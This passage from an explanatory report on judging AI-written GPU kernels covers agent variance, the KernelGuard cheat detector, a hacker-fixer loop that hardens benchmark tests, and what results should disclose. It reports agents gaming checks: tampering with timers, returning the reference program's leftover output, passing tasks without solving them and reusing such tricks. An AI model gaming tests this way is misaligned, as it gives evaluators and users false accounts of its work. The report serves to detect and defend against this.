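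| Model: Qwen instead of OSS | 1.26× faster on simple loops in C, 7.3× on neural-network models on one GPU |
| Language: HIP instead of Triton | 1.31× faster for Qwen and 1.51× for Kimi, 0.91× for OSS |
| Agent software: three alternatives to plain Claude Code | 1.14× on average, not statistically significant |
| Feedback: no scores and one submission, instead of unlimited use of both | 0.88×, at a 1.69× lower token cost |

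The best language depends on the model, and the gap between two models depends on the task, so a ranking from one language and one kind of kernel may not hold for other languages or kernels.

The comparisons of agent software are too noisy to show that the choice of software doesn't matter. When Qwen tried to speed up the same text-search kernel 20 times under identical conditions, the results ranged from 0.51× to about 100×, with a median of 9.65×. Reporting only the best run would overstate the typical gain about tenfold, so evaluators should also report the average or median. Budanaz and colleagues estimate that with one attempt at each of 40 kernels, they can reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.3× for OSS and 2.0× for Qwen. For the 20 kernels on which they compared agent software, the same formula gives minimums of about 1.4× and 2.6×.

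Of the study's 48 comparisons, which also cover changes such as extra instructions and tools, 6 showed a significant difference in speed, 5 showed that any difference was small, and 37 were inconclusive. None of the comparisons included proprietary models.

### KernelGuard

*KernelBot* is an open platform for GPU programming competitions, where people and agents submit kernels. Its evaluation code is public, so participants can study it for weaknesses. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes the detector that now screens these submissions. The detector first applies fixed rules written by experts, such as rules that match code that tampers with the timer. It also flags times faster than the hardware allows. An AI judge with access to tools then looks for new tricks, and the findings it is most confident in become new rules,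 which take almost no compute to apply.

Over a total of 32 days in three AMD competitions, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were identified as hacks before KernelGuard was introduced, and 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) afterwards. The drop is encouraging, but both counts omit hacks that nobody recognised. Some participants may also have stopped cheating for other reasons as the competitions went on.

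Baslak and colleagues' summary gives no false-alarm rate, which matters when most submissions are honest. If KernelGuard had a 1% false-alarm rate on the honest submissions in the second period, it would wrongly flag about 400 kernels, more than the 152 hacks. The *KernelGuard* page on PyPI describes a strict mode that flags more submissions for review and a tool for comparing the rules with manual reviews.

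### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues look for weaknesses before a benchmark goes into use. They told three leading models to pass 1,968 computer tasks from five benchmarks without solving them. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%), although they could not see the test code. An AI judge decided which passes were cheating, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked its decisions on the first 49 of these tasks by hand.

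Three agents then work in a loop. A hacker tries to pass the test without doing the work, and a fixer changes the test to block the hacker's method. A solver then attempts the task without cheating, and the change stays only if the solver still passes. Unlike a normal participant, the hacker can read the test code in most rounds. Tasks that use the same harness share their fixes.

The hacker and fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash. Zhong and colleagues tested the results with stronger models, using exploits from public reports and attacks the models generated.

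| Share that passed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7's own attacks | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest attempts | 76.1% | 65.2% |

On Terminal Bench, which tests general computer work, the new tests rejected about one in seven honest attempts that would have passed before. For example, in a task to repair a logistic regression program, the fixer added a check that compares the solution's gradients with the reference program's. This check also rejects valid solutions that add regularisation.

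The KernelBench loop had a worse problem in that its final harness rejected every honest kernel in the test. To save money, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with the reference program, which never uses the standard PyTorch function for loading custom CUDA code. The fixer had blocked that function. In one more call, the fixer relaxed two of the defences. The harness then accepted 98% of Gemini's honest kernels and 92% of Opus's, and still blocked all the attacks.

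The 0% figures also cover only large false gains, since an attack counted as successful only if the harness reported a speedup of at least 12×. An exploit that raised the reported speedup from 1× to 3× would count as blocked. The attackers also got no feedback from the new harness, and an agent that can try repeatedly might find a way around it.

The experiments cost about $5,000 in model fees, and those on KernelBench also took about 48 hours on eight H200 GPUs. Some tasks cannot be fixed at this level. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

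### Static rules, AI judges and human review

Static rules examine code without running it. Gallego notes that a simple text search for branches on a setting's value would have flagged every kernel that recognised the settings explicitly, but missed the kernel that had no added branch. Rules can also examine the benchmark itself. *BenchShield* (2026) reports that its static analysis finds 77% to 100% of known exploits on three benchmarks from the task files alone, compared with 23% to 94% for an earlier tool.

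Rules that are too broad exclude honest work. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, bans handing the whole computation to an existing library but allows new kernels to use low-level building blocks.

AI judges can recognise tricks that no rule describes. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) gives its judge the hardware limit along with the code, so the judge can spot impossible speeds. The paper also finds that after an agent cheats in one attempt, later attempts tend to reuse the trick, so an evaluator should screen kernels during the search as well as at the end.

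Judges also produce both false positives and false negatives, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' audit. The judges there had instructions to consider whether a kernel is correct for arbitrary inputs, which may explain why both flagged the legitimate kernel written for exactly 64 channels. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, one programmer's account of a METR challenge in which Claude looks for cheating, also reports false positives.

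Human review takes the most time of the three. Reading all 10,633 programs graded in HPCAgent-Bench would take more than 5,000 hours at half an hour each. Reading only the 54 that automatic checks flagged would take 27 hours, but reviewers would then depend on the checks to flag the right programs. Reviewers can also overlook numerical errors, such as the slightly wrong constant in one of Gallego's kernels.

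| Method | Main blind spot | Typical false alarm | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static rules | New tricks, and losses that leave no trace in the code | Allowed library calls | Almost nothing per kernel |
| AI judge | Plausible code with subtle errors | Specialisation for a fixed size | One or more model calls per kernel |
| Human review | Numerical errors, and anything not sent for review | Disagreement about what the task allows | Expert time |

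Rules, AI judges and human review cannot replace running the kernel on inputs its maker did not expect. Evaluators could reasonably apply rules and held-out tests to every kernel first, then use an AI judge on those that pass, and have people review only the flagged cases and headline results.

### Do strict tests understate ability?

Strict tests can reject useful work, since a kernel written for the one size a company uses would fail a test with varied sizes. Writing separate code for each of several known settings can also be legitimate. In Gallego's experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a branch for each permitted setting of a hash function and tuned them all equally, and its gain carried over.

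Before testing a kernel, an evaluator can state the range of settings in which it has to work, then draw the held-out settings from that range. If the input size is fixed, the evaluator varies only the data. The evaluator can also publish separate figures for the fixed size and for general use.

In HPCAgent-Bench, agents limited to one submission produced slower programs when they could not see any scores. When they could request scores freely, they did about as well as agents with unlimited submissions. An evaluator can therefore give agents plenty of feedback on one set of inputs and keep another set for a single final grade.

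### An invented headline, step by step

Suppose a company announces that its agent makes kernels 1.8× faster on average. The company, the kernels and all the numbers in this example are invented. The figure is the arithmetic mean for ten kernels on an H200, using the best of eight attempts at each and PyTorch's default settings as the baseline:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
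| 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The ten speedups add up to 18.0 before the evaluator tests the kernels. If a kernel fails a test, the user keeps the original program, so the kernel's speedup counts as 1.0.

| Test | What changes | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on TF32 for both programs | The baseline doubles in speed for B and C, which fall to 1.5 and 1.2 | 15.3 | 1.53× |
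| Add negative inputs | E gives wrong answers | 14.8 | 1.48× |
| Run the reference in a separate process | A had returned the reference's leftover output | 10.8 | 1.08× |
| Keep the original wherever it is faster | H, I and J rise to 1.0 | 11.5 | 1.15× |
| Lock the clock, clear the cache and repeat the runs | F falls to 1.1 | 11.4 | 1.14× |
| Try sizes the agent has not seen | D is slower than the original | 10.8 | 1.08× |

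Only B, C and F are still faster than the originals. Over all eight attempts, they average 1.3×, 1.1× and 1.0×. The other seven kernels average 1.0×, so the average across all ten is 1.04×.

The last step is to run the new kernels in the user's program, which takes 100 milliseconds with the original kernels. B accounts for 30 of them, C for 12 and F for 11. The new kernels should reduce these to 20, 10 and 10, for a total of 87 milliseconds and a speedup of 1.15×. The program actually takes 90 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.11×, because the new version of B needs its data in a different order and rearranging it takes 3 milliseconds. The speedup is still more than the kernels' average of 1.08× because the kernel that gained most also takes the most time.

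The company could then defend this statement: "On an H200 with TF32 on, the best of eight attempts sped up three of ten kernels by 1.1× to 1.5×, including at sizes the agent had not seen. These three kernels make our program 1.11× faster. A single attempt gives an average speedup of 1.04× across all ten kernels." The company could add that kernel D is 1.6× faster at one fixed size. The statement does not cover how the agent would do on other problems, so the evaluator did not need to test any.

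### What a published result should disclose

At a minimum, readers need the following:

- the model, agent software, programming language, hardware, software versions and number format
- the baseline and its settings
- the test inputs and tolerance, with the share of planted faults that the check misses and of correct kernels that it rejects
- the number of attempts, the best and average results, and how failures count
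- what feedback the agent received, and how often
- the result for each problem, not just the mean
- correctness and speed on held-out settings, and the range of settings the kernel supports
- the effect on a whole program, or a statement that nobody has measured it
- the cost of the search, including tokens
- the code of the kernels, so that outsiders can check them, as they did with Sakana's
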